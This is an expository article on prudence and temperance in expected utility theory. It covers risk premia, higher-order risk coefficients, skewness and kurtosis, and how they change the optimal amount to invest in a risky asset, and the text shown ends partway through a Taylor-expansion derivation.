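# Prudence, Temperance and the Optimal Amount of Risk under Expected Utility

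## The choice between a safe and a risky asset

Prudence and temperance are properties of a person's attitude to risk. They are part of expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice among uncertain outcomes. The theory represents a person's preferences by a utility function, a curve that assigns a number to every level of wealth. The curve's second derivative governs risk aversion, or dislike of risk. Prudence depends on the third derivative and temperance on the fourth. The economist Miles Kimball introduced both terms in the early 1990s, starting with prudence in his work on how much people save when their future income is uncertain. Both properties also matter for the simpler decision of how much money to put into a risky asset, such as shares, rather than a safe one.

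The usual approximation for how much to invest in the risky asset uses only three numbers: the asset's average return above the safe return, the variance of its return, and the investor's risk aversion. This approximation is often good, but when it is inaccurate, prudence and temperance account for much of the error.

### Expected utility and the price of a risk

A gamble's average payoff can far exceed what people would pay to play it. Nicolas Bernoulli described an example in 1713. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is one ducat if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with every further toss. The average payoff is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·4 and so on, which is infinite because every term equals ½, yet hardly anyone would pay more than a few ducats to play. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people average the utility of the prizes, and that each extra ducat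 adds less utility than the one before. In *Risk and Choice*, Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013) report that a player with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 10 ducats would pay at most 2.88 ducats.

In symbols, if wealth W takes the values W₁, W₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, its expected utility is

E u(W) = p₁u(W₁) + p₂u(W₂) + …

and the person picks whichever option makes this largest. (E stands for the average over outcomes throughout.) John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses in this way. The contested axiom is independence: if you prefer lottery P to lottery Q, you should also prefer "P if the coin lands heads, R if tails" to "Q if heads, R if tails", whatever R is. Experiments find people who violate it systematically. Even so, as Gollier and colleagues observe, no rival theory of choice under risk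 has as many users.

A person is risk averse if they turn down every gamble with an average payoff of zero. This is equivalent to their utility function u being concave, that is, bending downwards, with u'' negative. A concave curve lies below its tangents, so for wealth w and a gamble ε with mean zero, u(w + ε) ≤ u(w) + u'(w)ε. Averaging both sides removes the last term and leaves E u(w + ε) ≤ u(w), so the gamble is not worth taking. Conversely, if a person turns down every zero-mean gamble with two outcomes, u is concave by definition.

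How much does the risk hurt? The certainty equivalent is the sure wealth that the person likes exactly as much as the gamble, and the risk premium π is the gap between average wealth and the certainty equivalent:

u(w − π) = E u(w + ε).

It is the most the person would pay to be rid of the risk. There is rarely an exact formula for π, but Pratt (2013), in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, the reprint of a paper from 1964, related it to a local measure of risk aversion. The derivation expands both sides around w. On the left, u(w − π) ≈ u(w) − πu'(w). On the right the first-order term vanishes, because ε has mean zero, so the expansion has to go one step further: E u(w + ε) ≈ u(w) + ½σ²u''(w), where σ² is the average of ε². Setting the two equal gives

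π ≈ ½Aσ², with A = −u''(w)/u'(w).

The expansion on the left side can stop a step earlier because π is about as small as σ², so π² is negligible. The expansion on the right side needs a condition on the risk. *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Ewald, 2026) shows that a rare but large loss can violate this condition.

Suppose a person with log utility and $100 faces an even chance of winning or losing $20. The certainty equivalent is √(120 × 80) = $97.98, so the true risk premium is $2.02. For log utility, A is 1/W, here 0.01, and the variance is 400, so Pratt's formula gives ½ × 0.01 × 400 = $2.00. The formula is less accurate when the stake is $50, giving $12.50 when the true premium is $13.40.

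A is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, also called the Arrow-Pratt coefficient because Kenneth Arrow arrived at it independently. Multiplying it by wealth gives relative risk aversion. The definition divides u'' by u' because multiplying u by a positive constant changes u'' but not the person's choices, so u'' alone cannot measure risk aversion. *Single-Period Portfolio Choice and Asset Pricing* (2020) illustrates this with the exponential function −e^(−bW). As wealth grows, u'' approaches zero, but u' shrinks at the same rate, so A equals b at every level of wealth. A very rich person with this utility would therefore pay as much as a poor one to insure against the same risk.

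Although A is a local measure, it can be used to compare people's attitudes to large risks. If one person's A is at least as high as another's at every level of wealth, the first will pay at least as large a premium to avoid any risk; HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* sets out the proof. A's value at a single level of wealth is not enough to determine a person's attitude to every risk. That takes the whole function A(W), from which one can recover u by integrating twice.

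### Variance, skewness and kurtosis

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation σ. Two further numbers describe the shape of a distribution. For a return x with mean m,

skewness s = E(x − m)³/σ³ and kurtosis κ = E(x − m)⁴/σ⁴.

Dividing by powers of σ removes the units, so doubling every payoff leaves skewness and kurtosis unchanged. Skewness is negative when the long tail is on the loss side and positive when it is on the gain side. Kurtosis is high when much of the variance comes from a few outcomes far from the mean. A normal distribution has s = 0 and κ = 3.

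The four gambles below all have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Gamble | Outcomes | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even coin | +1 or −1, probability ½ each | 0 | 1 |
| Rare loss | +½ with probability ⅘, −2 with probability ⅕ | −1.5 | 3.25 |
| Rare gain | −½ with probability ⅘, +2 with probability ⅕ | +1.5 | 3.25 |
| Long tails | +2 or −2, probability ⅛ each, otherwise 0 | 0 | 4 |

For the rare loss, for instance, the average cube is ⅘ × (½)³ + ⅕ × (−2)³ = 0.1 − 1.6 = −1.5. Cubing keeps the sign of each outcome and gives larger outcomes more weight, so one loss of 2 outweighs four gains of ½, although they cancel in the mean.

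### The investor's problem

An investor starts with wealth W₀, puts an amount α into a risky asset with return r, and keeps the rest in a safe asset with return r₀. Final wealth is

(W₀ − α)(1 + r₀) + α(1 + r) = W₀(1 + r₀) + α(r − r₀).

Call the first part safe wealth, w: it is what the investor ends up with if everything stays in the safe asset. Call r − r₀ the excess return, x, with mean m and standard deviation σ. The investor then chooses α, the exposure, to maximize

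E u(w + αx),

which Border (2018), in *Investment and Risk Aversion*, calls "a prettier problem" than the version with two returns in it. When W₀ is 1, the exposure is also the share of wealth in the risky asset. An exposure above W₀ means borrowing to invest, and a negative one means selling the asset short. Both can run into trouble with utility functions such as the logarithm, which has no value at negative wealth. With log utility, then, α has to stay within the range that keeps w + αx positive in every outcome.

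Differentiating with respect to α and setting the result to zero gives the first-order condition:

E[x u'(w + αx)] = 0.

This is a weighted average of the excess return, with each outcome weighted by marginal utility, the value of one more dollar in that outcome. An investor with a positive exposure is poorer when x is negative, so bad returns get more weight than good ones. A larger exposure widens this difference in weights, and the investor stops buying when the difference is just large enough to offset the positive mean, making the weighted average zero.

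Differentiating again gives E[x² u''(w + αx)], which is negative for a risk-averse investor because x² ≥ 0 and u'' < 0. So the objective is concave in α, and any solution of the first-order condition is its only maximum. As Border points out, a solution exists only if x is negative with some probability. Otherwise the investor could borrow at the safe rate and buy the risky asset without limit, with no chance of a loss.

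At zero exposure, wealth is certain, so marginal utility is the same in every outcome and the slope of expected utility is m·u'(w). A risk-averse investor's optimal exposure therefore has the same sign as the mean excess return m. She holds a positive amount of the risky asset if and only if m is positive, however risk averse she is and however volatile the asset. This is because a small exposure α brings an average gain of αm, while its risk premium, by Pratt's formula, is about ½Aα²σ². When m is positive, the gain exceeds the premium for small enough α.

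Some economists count this result against the theory. *Single-Period Portfolio Choice and Asset Pricing* reports Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler's argument that, because people often refuse modest gambles with a positive average payoff, concave utility cannot plausibly describe choices at small stakes. This is a serious objection to expected utility as a description of behaviour, but it does not change what someone who maximizes expected utility should hold.

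### Four families of utility functions

Most applied work uses one of a few functional forms.

| Family | Utility u(W) | Absolute risk aversion A(W) |
|---|---|---|
| CRRA (constant relative risk aversion) | W^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln W when γ = 1 | γ/W |
| CARA (constant absolute risk aversion) | −e^(−aW) | a |
| Quadratic | W − ½bW², for W below 1/b | b/(1 − bW) |
| HARA (hyperbolic absolute risk aversion) | [γ/(1−γ)]·(k + W/γ)^(1−γ) | 1/(k + W/γ) |

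The parameters a, b and, in the CRRA row, γ are positive. Under HARA, 1/A is a linear function of wealth, k + W/γ. The other three are special cases of HARA. Setting k to zero gives CRRA, letting γ grow without bound gives CARA, and setting γ to −1 gives quadratic utility.

The utility families differ in how the risky holding changes with wealth. Border proves that a positive exposure grows with wealth when A falls with wealth, and shrinks when A rises. A CRRA investor holds a fixed share of wealth in the risky asset and a CARA investor a fixed amount. A quadratic investor holds less as wealth grows, which is implausible, and according to HET Website, John Hicks and Arrow both objected to quadratic utility on this ground. Beyond W = 1/b, more money also makes the quadratic investor worse off. The quadratic form is still used because it is convenient, since expected utility then depends only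 on the mean and variance of wealth.

### The familiar rule

For most combinations of utility and return, the first-order condition has no tidy solution. The standard approximation is

α ≈ m/(Aσ²),

with A taken at safe wealth. The investor buys more when the mean excess return is higher and less when variance or risk aversion is. One can also state the rule through the Sharpe ratio S = m/σ, the mean excess return per unit of standard deviation: the investor picks the exposure at which the standard deviation of final wealth is S/A.

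*Expected Utility Maximization and the Optimal Portfolio of Risky Assets* (Whelan, 2026) lists three traditional ways to derive the rule and its extension to many assets. One assumes that the investor cares only about mean and variance. Another, due to Robert Merton, assumes that a CRRA investor trades continuously and that asset values follow geometric Brownian motion. The third combines CARA utility with normally distributed returns. Sigalov's *Asset Pricing Notes. Chapter 2* shows in a few lines that the rule is exact in this case. Outside such special cases, the rule is the leading term of an expansion for small mean excess returns.

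The rule depends on u only through its first two derivatives at w, so in effect it treats marginal utility as a straight line. It omits the third derivative, which measures how marginal utility curves, and the fourth, which measures how that curvature changes. It also omits the skewness and kurtosis of the risky asset's return.

An example shows the effect of this omission. Suppose the safe return is zero, initial wealth is 1, and the risky asset has a mean excess return of 5% and a standard deviation of 25%, with the shape of each of the four gambles in turn. The even coin, for example, becomes a gain of 30% or a loss of 20%. Three investors have absolute risk aversion of 1 at safe wealth: one with quadratic utility (b = ½), one with CARA utility (a = 1) and one with log utility. The rule gives an exposure of 0.05/0.0625 = 0.80 in all twelve cases. Solving the first-order condition exactly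 gives the following exposures.

| Shape of the return | Rule | Quadratic | CARA | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even coin | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Rare loss | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Rare gain | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 1.21 |
| Long tails | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The rule is within about 4% for every investor with the even coin. With the skewed returns, it is far off for the log investor, who should put 63% of her wealth into the asset with the rare loss and borrow to buy the one with the rare gain. The quadratic investor holds the same amount of all four assets because the third and fourth derivatives of quadratic utility are zero, so the shape of the return doesn't affect the choice.

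## What prudence and temperance are, and how they relate to risk aversion

The three investors in the last example differ in the third and fourth derivatives of their utility. These derivatives are hard to picture, but prudence and temperance can also be described plainly in terms of choices. Economists use each word in two senses. It can mean a preference between pairs of simple lotteries, which a person either has or lacks, or a coefficient (P for prudence, T for temperance) that measures how strong the attitude is.

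### Where would you put an extra risk?

Suppose you have $100 and a coin toss will decide whether you lose $20 or nothing. You must choose one of the two results to be followed by a second gamble, with an even chance of winning or losing $10. A prudent person chooses the result with no loss, where she is richer.

Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2005), in *Putting Risk in its Proper Place*, turned this choice into a definition. Let k be a sure loss and ε a risk with mean zero. A person is prudent if, at every level of wealth W and for every k and ε, she likes a 50-50 chance of

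W − k or W + ε

at least as much as a 50-50 chance of

W or W − k + ε.

With log utility and the numbers above, attaching the gamble to the better result leaves her with $80 half the time, and with $90 or $110 a quarter of the time each. Expected utility is ½ ln 80 + ¼ ln 90 + ¼ ln 110 = 4.4911. Attaching it to the loss gives ½ ln 100 + ¼ ln 70 + ¼ ln 90 = 4.4897. The certainty equivalents are $89.22 and $89.09, so attaching the gamble to the better result is worth only 13 cents to her. Both lotteries have a mean of $90 and a variance of 150, so someone who looked only at mean and variance would see no difference between them.

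Temperance replaces the sure loss with a second zero-mean risk, independent of the first. A temperate person likes a 50-50 chance of

W + ε₁ or W + ε₂

at least as much as a 50-50 chance of

W or W + ε₁ + ε₂,

again for all levels of wealth and all such risks. She would rather be sure of facing one of the two risks than have an even chance of facing both or neither. With log utility, $100, and risks of ±$10 and ±$20, keeping the risks apart gives an expected utility of 4.5925, against 4.5921 for putting them together. The difference is worth about 3 cents. This time the two lotteries agree in mean, variance and skewness, and differ in kurtosis, which is 1.36 with the risks apart and 3.28 with them together.

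A risk-averse person regards k, ε₁ and ε₂ as harms, and under both definitions she prefers not to face two harms at once. Temperance is still a demanding condition because it must hold for every pair of independent risks, including a very large one paired with a tiny one. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger concede that in such cases the certainty of the outcome "no risk at all" might lead many people to make the intemperate choice.

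### From the lotteries to the derivatives

The link between these choices and the utility function runs through the utility premium, the loss in expected utility from taking on a risk:

θ(W) = u(W) − E u(W + ε).

The utility premium is positive for a risk-averse person. Unlike the risk premium π, it is in units of utility, not money. Multiplying both sides of the prudence comparison by two and moving terms around gives

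u(W − k) − E u(W − k + ε) ≥ u(W) − E u(W + ε), or θ(W − k) ≥ θ(W).

So a prudent person is one for whom the same risk hurts less at higher wealth. Since k can be as small as we like, the condition amounts to θ'(W) ≤ 0, which is

E u'(W + ε) ≥ u'(W).

By Jensen's inequality, this holds for every zero-mean ε and every W exactly when marginal utility u' is convex, meaning u''' ≥ 0. In the numerical example, θ is 0.00787 at $80 and 0.00503 at $100. The two expected utilities differ by half the gap between these values, or 0.0014.

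Temperance takes the same step once more. Let θ be the utility premium for ε₁. The preference for separate risks then becomes

E θ(W + ε₂) ≥ θ(W),

so θ must be convex: the pain of the first risk has to rise, on average, when the second one makes wealth uncertain. Differentiating θ twice turns this into u''(W) ≥ E u''(W + ε₁). That holds for every zero-mean risk exactly when u'' is concave, or u'''' ≤ 0.

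Neither argument assumes that the person is risk averse, which matters for the discussion of risk lovers below. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger extend the construction to derivatives of every order by nesting lotteries. The signs alternate, with u' positive, u'' negative, u''' positive and so on. Most commonly used utility functions follow this pattern at every order.

One can offer people these lotteries without assuming expected utility, but linking their choices to the derivatives of a utility function depends on that assumption. In *Risk Apportionment*, Eeckhoudt, Laeven and Schlesinger (2017) compare expected utility with Menahem Yaari's dual theory, in which people distort probabilities but not payoffs. An expected-utility maximizer whose utility function has a zero third derivative is indifferent between the two prudence lotteries. In their example, a dual-theory chooser whose probability-weighting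 function has a zero third derivative prefers the lottery that adds the risk to the worse outcome.

### Measuring how strong the attitude is

Economists studied the derivatives of utility before they defined prudence and temperance through lotteries. Hayne Leland in 1968 and Agnar Sandmo in 1970 noticed that the third derivative determines whether people save more when their future income becomes uncertain. Carmen Menezes, C. Geiss and John Tressler first named a positive third derivative in 1980, calling it "downside risk aversion". Kimball introduced the term "prudence" in 1990, and both terms imply the same sign of u'''. Deck and Schlesinger (2012), in *Consistency of Higher Order Risk Preferences*, trace "temperance" to a 1992 dictionary article, also by Kimball. The working-paper version, Kimball (1991), *Precautionary Motives for Holding Assets*, describes temperance as the desire to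 moderate total exposure to risk.

Kimball's measure of prudence copies Pratt's measure of risk aversion, with marginal utility in place of utility. The precautionary premium ψ solves

u'(w − ψ) = E u'(w + ε).

It is the sure loss of wealth that would raise marginal utility by as much as the risk does. Expanding both sides as in Pratt's derivation, the left is about u'(w) − ψu''(w) and the right about u'(w) + ½σ²u'''(w), so

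ψ ≈ ½Pσ², with P = −u'''(w)/u''(w).

For log utility, P is 2/W. With $100 and a risk of ±$10, the approximation gives ½ × 0.02 × 100 = $1.00, which is exact here. The risk premium for the same gamble is 50 cents, so a log investor would pay that much to avoid it. If she has to keep the gamble, it raises her expected marginal utility as much as losing $1 would.

The premium determines how much a person saves against future risk. In *A Complete Characterization of Downside Risk Preference*, Keenan and Snow (2023) consider a person with the same income in two periods, no interest and no impatience. Without risk, she saves nothing. When the second period's income becomes risky, she saves until marginal utility is equal in the two periods, which happens at s = ½ψ. She saves only half the premium because each dollar saved narrows the gap between the periods by two dollars, lowering wealth now and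 raising it later. A log saver with $100 in each period and a future risk of ±$10 would save about 50 cents.

The coefficient of temperance has the same form, T = −u''''/u'''. Repeating the expansion with u'' in place of u' shows that a sure loss of about ½Tσ² would change u'' by as much as the risk does.

Hammitt's *Downside Risk Aversion vs Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (2022) describes another measure of prudence, which Paan Jindapon and colleagues proposed in 2021 and which is based on the lotteries themselves. It is how far the probability of the better state must rise before the person no longer cares which state carries the risk. When the better state is more likely, a risk attached to it is also more likely to occur, which offsets the advantage of bearing it while rich. The log investor with states of $80 and $100 becomes indifferent when the chance of the better state has risen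 from 50% to about 61%. This measure has the advantage of needing no units, but it depends on the particular loss and risk in the question.

### When does risk aversion fall with wealth?

The coefficients P and T govern how risk aversion changes as a person gets richer. Differentiating A = −u''/u' gives

A' = −u'''/u' + (u''/u')².

The second term is A². The first is −AP, because multiplying A by P cancels u'' and leaves u'''/u'. Therefore

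A' = A(A − P).

For a risk-averse person, then, absolute risk aversion falls with wealth exactly when P exceeds A. The same differentiation one order up gives

P' = P(P − T),

so a prudent person's prudence falls with wealth exactly when T exceeds P. The two conditions together make up what Kimball (1993) calls standard risk aversion.

The first identity has a counterpart for risks of any size. If one differentiates the definition of the risk premium, u(W − π) = E u(W + ε), with respect to W, the right side becomes E u'(W + ε), which is u'(W − ψ) by the definition of the precautionary premium. So

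u'(W − π)(1 − π') = u'(W − ψ).

If the risk premium π falls as wealth rises, 1 − π' is greater than 1, so marginal utility must be higher at W − ψ than at W − π. ψ must therefore be larger than π, as it is for the log investor, whose ψ is $1.00 and π is 50 cents.

Decreasing risk aversion implies prudence, but the converse is false. Prudence requires only that P be positive, while decreasing risk aversion requires P to be larger than A. The two are easy to confuse because both mean that risk does less harm to a richer person. The introduction to Schneider and Sutter (2026), *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, incorrectly states that prudence implies decreasing risk aversion, as the paper's own later formula shows.

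Hammitt traces the difference between prudence and decreasing risk aversion to how each measures harm. Prudence concerns the utility premium θ, the pain of the risk, while decreasing risk aversion concerns the risk premium π, which for a small risk is about θ/u'. Greater wealth can change π through both the pain and the value of the dollars one would give up to avoid the risk. With CARA utility, as wealth rises, pain and marginal utility fall at the same rate, so the risk premium stays constant even though the person is prudent. With quadratic utility, the pain is the same at every wealth level but marginal utility falls, so the risk premium rises.

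In an intermediate case, a person is prudent but becomes more risk averse as wealth rises. Hammitt constructs a cubic utility function with a small positive third derivative and adds the same small risk at a low and then at a higher level of wealth. The utility premium falls from 10 to 7.8, in hundred-thousandths, while the risk premium rises from 2.5 to 3.2. Doubling the third derivative makes the risk premium fall too, from 2.5 to 2.1.

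Most risk-averse people should be prudent on this account. In the example with states of $80 and $100, adding the ±$10 gamble to the lower state reduces its certainty equivalent to $79.37 for the log investor, which spreads the two states further apart. Adding it to the upper state instead reduces that state's certainty equivalent to $99.50, which brings them closer together. Someone who dislikes spread will put the gamble in the upper state unless doing so lowers the average certainty equivalent by much more. That can happen only if the risk premium is larger at higher wealth. Quadratic utility is the borderline case, where the larger risk premium exactly offsets the benefit of the smaller spread.

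Mario Menegatti's 2001 proof, which Hammitt cites, gives a further reason to expect a positive third derivative. If more money always increases utility, each extra dollar always adds less than the one before, and u''' never changes sign, then u''' must be positive. If u''' were always negative, marginal utility would fall ever faster and eventually cross zero.

### One number in the HARA family

The HARA family, in which 1/A = k + W/γ, ties all three coefficients together. (The k here is the constant in the utility function, not a loss.) Differentiating A = 1/(k + W/γ) gives A' = −A²/γ. Putting this into A' = A(A − P) and solving for P, we get P = A(1 + 1/γ), so the prudence ratio is

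p = P/A = 1 + 1/γ.

Since p doesn't depend on wealth, P falls at the same proportional rate as A, and P'/P = −A/γ. The second identity then gives T = P + A/γ, so

t = T/A = 1 + 2/γ = 2p − 1.

Choosing p therefore also fixes t. The table multiplies each absolute coefficient by wealth to give the relative ones.

| Utility | Relative risk aversion | Relative prudence | Relative temperance | p | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
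| CRRA | γ | γ + 1 | γ + 2 | 1 + 1/γ | 1 + 2/γ |
| Log | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| CARA | aW | aW | aW | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic | bW/(1 − bW) | 0 | undefined | 0 | undefined |

Temperance is undefined for quadratic utility because u''' and u'''' are both zero. The formula t = 2p − 1 would give −1, but the value doesn't matter because the fourth derivative, −APT·u', is zero for any T when P is zero.

In the CRRA row, a higher γ raises prudence but lowers the prudence ratio p, which is prudence divided by risk aversion. An investor with γ = ½ has p = 3, while one with γ = 10 has p = 1.1, close to the CARA value of 1.

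In this family too, decreasing risk aversion implies decreasing prudence, because t − p = p − 1, so t is greater than p whenever p is greater than 1.

These relationships do not hold for all preferences. Take the utility function −e^(−W) − ⅓e^(−3W), a sum of two CARA functions. At W = 0 its coefficients are A = 2, P = 2.5 and T = 2.8, so p is 1.25 and t is 1.4. With p at 1.25, HARA would require t to be 1.5. An economist who fits a CRRA curve to someone's choices between safe and risky options gets values for prudence and temperance without having measured either. Schneider and Sutter avoid such curves for this reason, and they note that experimental data do not match the relationships that common functional forms impose.

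### Rival measures, and people who like risk

P has u'' in its denominator, so its sign is misleading for risk lovers, whose u'' is positive. If a risk lover's u''' is also positive, P is negative even though she makes the prudent choice between the lotteries. Keenan and Snow point out that if her u''' is negative, P is positive even though she makes the imprudent choice.

Dividing u''' by u' avoids both errors, since u' is positive for anyone who wants more money. Crainich and Eeckhoudt (2007), in *On the intensity of downside risk aversion*, proposed u'''/u' as a complement to Kimball's coefficient, and Watt (2011), in *Allocative Downside Risk Aversion*, also credits the measure to Salvatore Modica and Marco Scarsini. This ratio equals AP, or A² − A' by the first identity. Schneider and Sutter use it in their experiment because it allows for prudent risk seekers.

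Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Trannoy (2013), in *Even (Mixed) Risk Lovers Are Prudent*, argue that some risk lovers are prudent and build up precautionary savings. Deck and Schlesinger explain the idea through the lotteries. A risk-averse person likes to combine good with bad, so she puts the unwelcome risk where there is no loss. A risk lover who likes to combine good with good puts the risk in the same place, because she sees it as a good thing. Both are therefore prudent, but they differ on temperance, since the risk lover prefers to have both risks in the same state.

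The argument depends on a preference for combining good with good, which risk lovers do not necessarily have. In a comment on the paper, Ebert (2013) observes that common risk-loving utility functions may not imply this preference. For example, the utility function W^1.5 has a positive second derivative and a negative third derivative, so a person with this utility is risk-loving but imprudent. A risk lover with utility W³ is prudent.

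The two measures also answer different questions about saving. P gives the amount a person will set aside when a risk appears. The ratio u'''/u' gives the change in the interest rate that would stop her from setting anything aside. If m is the gross return on saving that keeps saving at zero, then u'(y) = m·E u'(y + ε), and for a small risk

1 − m ≈ ½σ²·u'''/u'.

For the log saver with $100 and a future risk of ±$10, m is 0.99, which means she would need to lose 1% on her savings before the precautionary motive disappeared.

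Comparing two people's prudence is harder than comparing their risk aversion. If one person has a higher P than another at every level of wealth, Pratt's theorem applied to −u' implies that she has a larger precautionary premium for any zero-mean risk. But Keenan and Snow show that she does not necessarily increase her saving by more than the other person when a risk they already face grows.

A comparison based on third derivatives may not produce a sensible ranking either. Pratt's theorem also implies that one person is more risk averse than another when her utility is a concave transformation of the other's. By analogy, she would count as more downside risk averse when the transformation has a positive third derivative, but Keenan and Snow give a counterexample. The function −1/W is such a transformation of risk-neutral utility, W. Applying the same transformation again turns −1/W back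 into W, so the people with these two utilities would each count as more downside risk averse than the other.

They repair the ranking by also requiring the transformation to be concave, but the condition still depends, oddly, on which utility one starts from. A risk-averse person is more downside risk averse than a risk-neutral one as long as her P is positive. For the transformation from her utility back to risk neutrality to reduce both kinds of aversion, however, P must exceed 3A. Among CRRA investors, only those with γ below ½ meet this condition, which excludes the log investor.

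A third candidate, which Watt also mentions, is the Schwarzian derivative,

u'''/u' − (3/2)(u''/u')² = A²(p − 3/2).

The Schwarzian derivative always has opposite signs for a transformation and its inverse, so two people can never each rank above the other. However, its sign no longer shows whether someone is prudent. It is zero for −1/W and negative for CARA utility, yet people with either utility function make the prudent choice in every lottery pair.

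The choice between P and u'''/u' makes little difference for a risk-averse investor's portfolio. Anyone who knows A can convert one into the other, and dividing u'''/u' by A² gives the same prudence ratio p as dividing P by A.

### Why prudence isn't simply a liking for skewness

In the prudence pair, the two lotteries have the same mean and variance, and the one that prudent people choose always has the higher skewness. The third central moments differ by (3/2)kσ², where σ² is the variance of ε. In the example with $80 and $100, the skewness is +0.82 for the prudent choice and −0.82 for the other lottery. This does not show that a prudent person prefers higher skewness whenever two lotteries have the same mean and variance.

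Prudent people dislike increases in downside risk. Menezes, Geiss and Tressler defined such an increase as a particular kind of spread that leaves both mean and variance unchanged. As *Direction and Intensity of Risk Preference at the Third Order* recounts, they showed that the people who dislike every such increase are those with a positive u'''. Deck and Schlesinger note that an increase in downside risk always lowers skewness, but many pairs of risks with equal mean and variance differ in skewness without either having more downside risk.

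Here is such a pair, for a person with $100.

| Gamble | Outcomes | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even coin | win or lose $30 | $30 | 0 | 1 |
| Skewed gamble | lose $80 with probability 6.25%, win $100 with probability 5%, otherwise nothing | $30 | +0.67 | 9.3 |

Both gambles have a mean of zero. The log investor is prudent, but she prefers the coin flip, even though it has lower skewness. Its certainty equivalent is $95.39, against $93.62 for the other gamble. That gamble could lose her 80% of her wealth, and a 5% chance of doubling her wealth and a good chance of no change don't make up for that risk.

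A person with utility −(300 − W)³, for wealth below $300, is also risk averse and prudent. His third derivative is a positive constant, so his fourth and all later derivatives are zero. Only the first three moments therefore matter to him, and he takes the skewed gamble. The two prudent people disagree, so neither gamble has more downside risk than the other.

Patrick Brockett and Yehuda Kahane pointed out in 1992 that an expected-utility maximizer whose utility function has a positive third derivative does not always prefer the more positively skewed of two risks with equal mean and variance. The third derivative determines the weight on the third moment, but changing a distribution's skewness usually changes its higher moments too. Even the prudence lotteries can differ in more than skewness. In one pair that Eeckhoudt and colleagues use, the base lottery pays 2 or 3, and the added risk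 loses 2 with probability ⅓ and gains 1 with probability ⅔. Attaching the risk to the better outcome gives a skewness of 0.36 and a kurtosis of 1.64, compared with −1.79 and 4.2 when it is attached to the worse one.

In a separate article, Ebert (2013) characterizes prudence and temperance in terms of moments and concludes that all commonly used utility functions exhibit skewness preference and kurtosis aversion. The log investor chooses the coin, so skewness preference can't mean always preferring more skewness regardless of the other moments.

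Skewness is a reliable guide to prudent people's preferences in one common case, when both gambles have only two outcomes. *Skewness Preference, Risk Taking and Expected Utility Maximisation* shows that any two such gambles are comparable by skewness, so at equal mean and variance every prudent person prefers the more skewed one. Of the four gambles in the introduction, prudent people all rank the rare gain above the even coin and the even coin above the rare loss. The rule does not cover the fourth gamble, which has long tails, because it has three outcomes.

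Temperance is related to kurtosis in a similar way. Putting two independent risks with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ in the same state raises the fourth central moment by 3σ₁²σ₂², so temperate people avoid kurtosis in that comparison. *Do investors dislike kurtosis?* (2007) disputes the common inference that they dislike kurtosis in general. A negative fourth derivative of utility puts a negative weight on the fourth moment, but risks with the same mean, variance and skewness can still differ in their fifth and higher moments, which also affect expected utility.

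## Deriving the small-risk expansion step by step

Allowing for the curvature of marginal utility adds terms involving prudence and temperance to the usual rule, α ≈ m/(Aσ²). The derivation is a Taylor expansion followed by a lot of algebra, and two published versions contain slips in the algebra.

### What has to be small

The Taylor expansion requires the mean excess return to be small compared with the spread of excess returns, because that is when an investor takes little risk. Small returns alone are not enough. If every possible excess return fell by half, the investor would double her exposure, leaving the distribution of her final wealth, and therefore her risk, unchanged.

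Christian Gollier's textbook *The Economics of Risk and Time* (2001) therefore splits the excess return into two parts:

x = kμ + y, with E y = 0.

Here μ is a fixed positive number, y is the deviation of the return from its mean, and k scales the mean, m = kμ. Lowering k reduces the mean but doesn't change the distribution of y, so σ, s and κ stay the same. When k = 0, the mean is zero and a risk-averse investor holds none of the asset. The actual asset has k = 1.

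Take the log investor with safe wealth of 1 and the even coin from the introduction.

| k | Mean excess return | Standard deviation of return | Optimal exposure | Standard deviation of wealth | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 0.833 | 0.208 | 0.0417 |
| ½ | 2.5% | 25% | 0.404 | 0.101 | 0.0101 |
| 1/10 | 0.5% | 25% | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |

The asset is equally volatile in every row, and the investor's wealth is safer in the lower rows only because she holds less of the asset. The standard deviation of her wealth falls roughly in proportion to k, and her average gain falls roughly in proportion to k². Her wealth therefore stays close to w when k is small, so we can expand her marginal utility in a Taylor series around w.

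The implicit function theorem guarantees that the exposure itself has such a series. Write F(α, k) for the left side of the first-order condition, E[x u'(w + αx)]. At α = 0 and k = 0, the derivative of F with respect to α is u''(w)σ². Since this is not zero, a single smooth curve α(k) solves the condition near k = 0, provided that utility is smooth and the return doesn't have very long tails. The curve passes through the origin, so its series has no constant term:

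α = c₁k + c₂k² + c₃k³ + …

Gollier's version, which Whelan sets out for many assets, stops at c₁. The coefficient c₃ involves the fourth moment of the return, so at least that moment must be finite. *Quadratic Approximations of the Portfolio Selection Problem* deals with returns whose mean and variance are infinite, which the expansion here doesn't cover.

Evaluating the derivatives of utility at safe wealth matters. Pratt's formula for the risk premium expands around mean wealth, which is natural when the risk is given. Here, mean wealth is w + αm, which changes with the exposure α that the investor is choosing. Whelan points out that if one cuts off the series for utility around mean wealth at the second derivative, the third derivative reappears when one differentiates with respect to α. Some derivations then recover the usual rule by setting the mean to zero in some places and not in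 others. Expanding around safe wealth avoids this problem because safe wealth does not depend on α.

### Expanding the first-order condition

With u', u'' and so on standing for the derivatives at w, the Taylor series for marginal utility is

u'(w + αx) = u' + u''αx + ½u'''α²x² + (1/6)u''''α³x³ + …

The first-order condition requires the average of x times this to be zero. Dividing by u' as well turns the derivatives into the familiar coefficients, because

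u''/u' = −A, u'''/u' = AP, and u''''/u' = −APT.

The condition becomes

E x − Aα·E x² + ½AP·α²·E x³ − (1/6)APT·α³·E x⁴ + … = 0.

The next term contains α⁴. Since α is of order k, that term is of order k⁴ and can't affect c₁, c₂ or c₃. The fifth derivative of utility therefore doesn't appear in the result.

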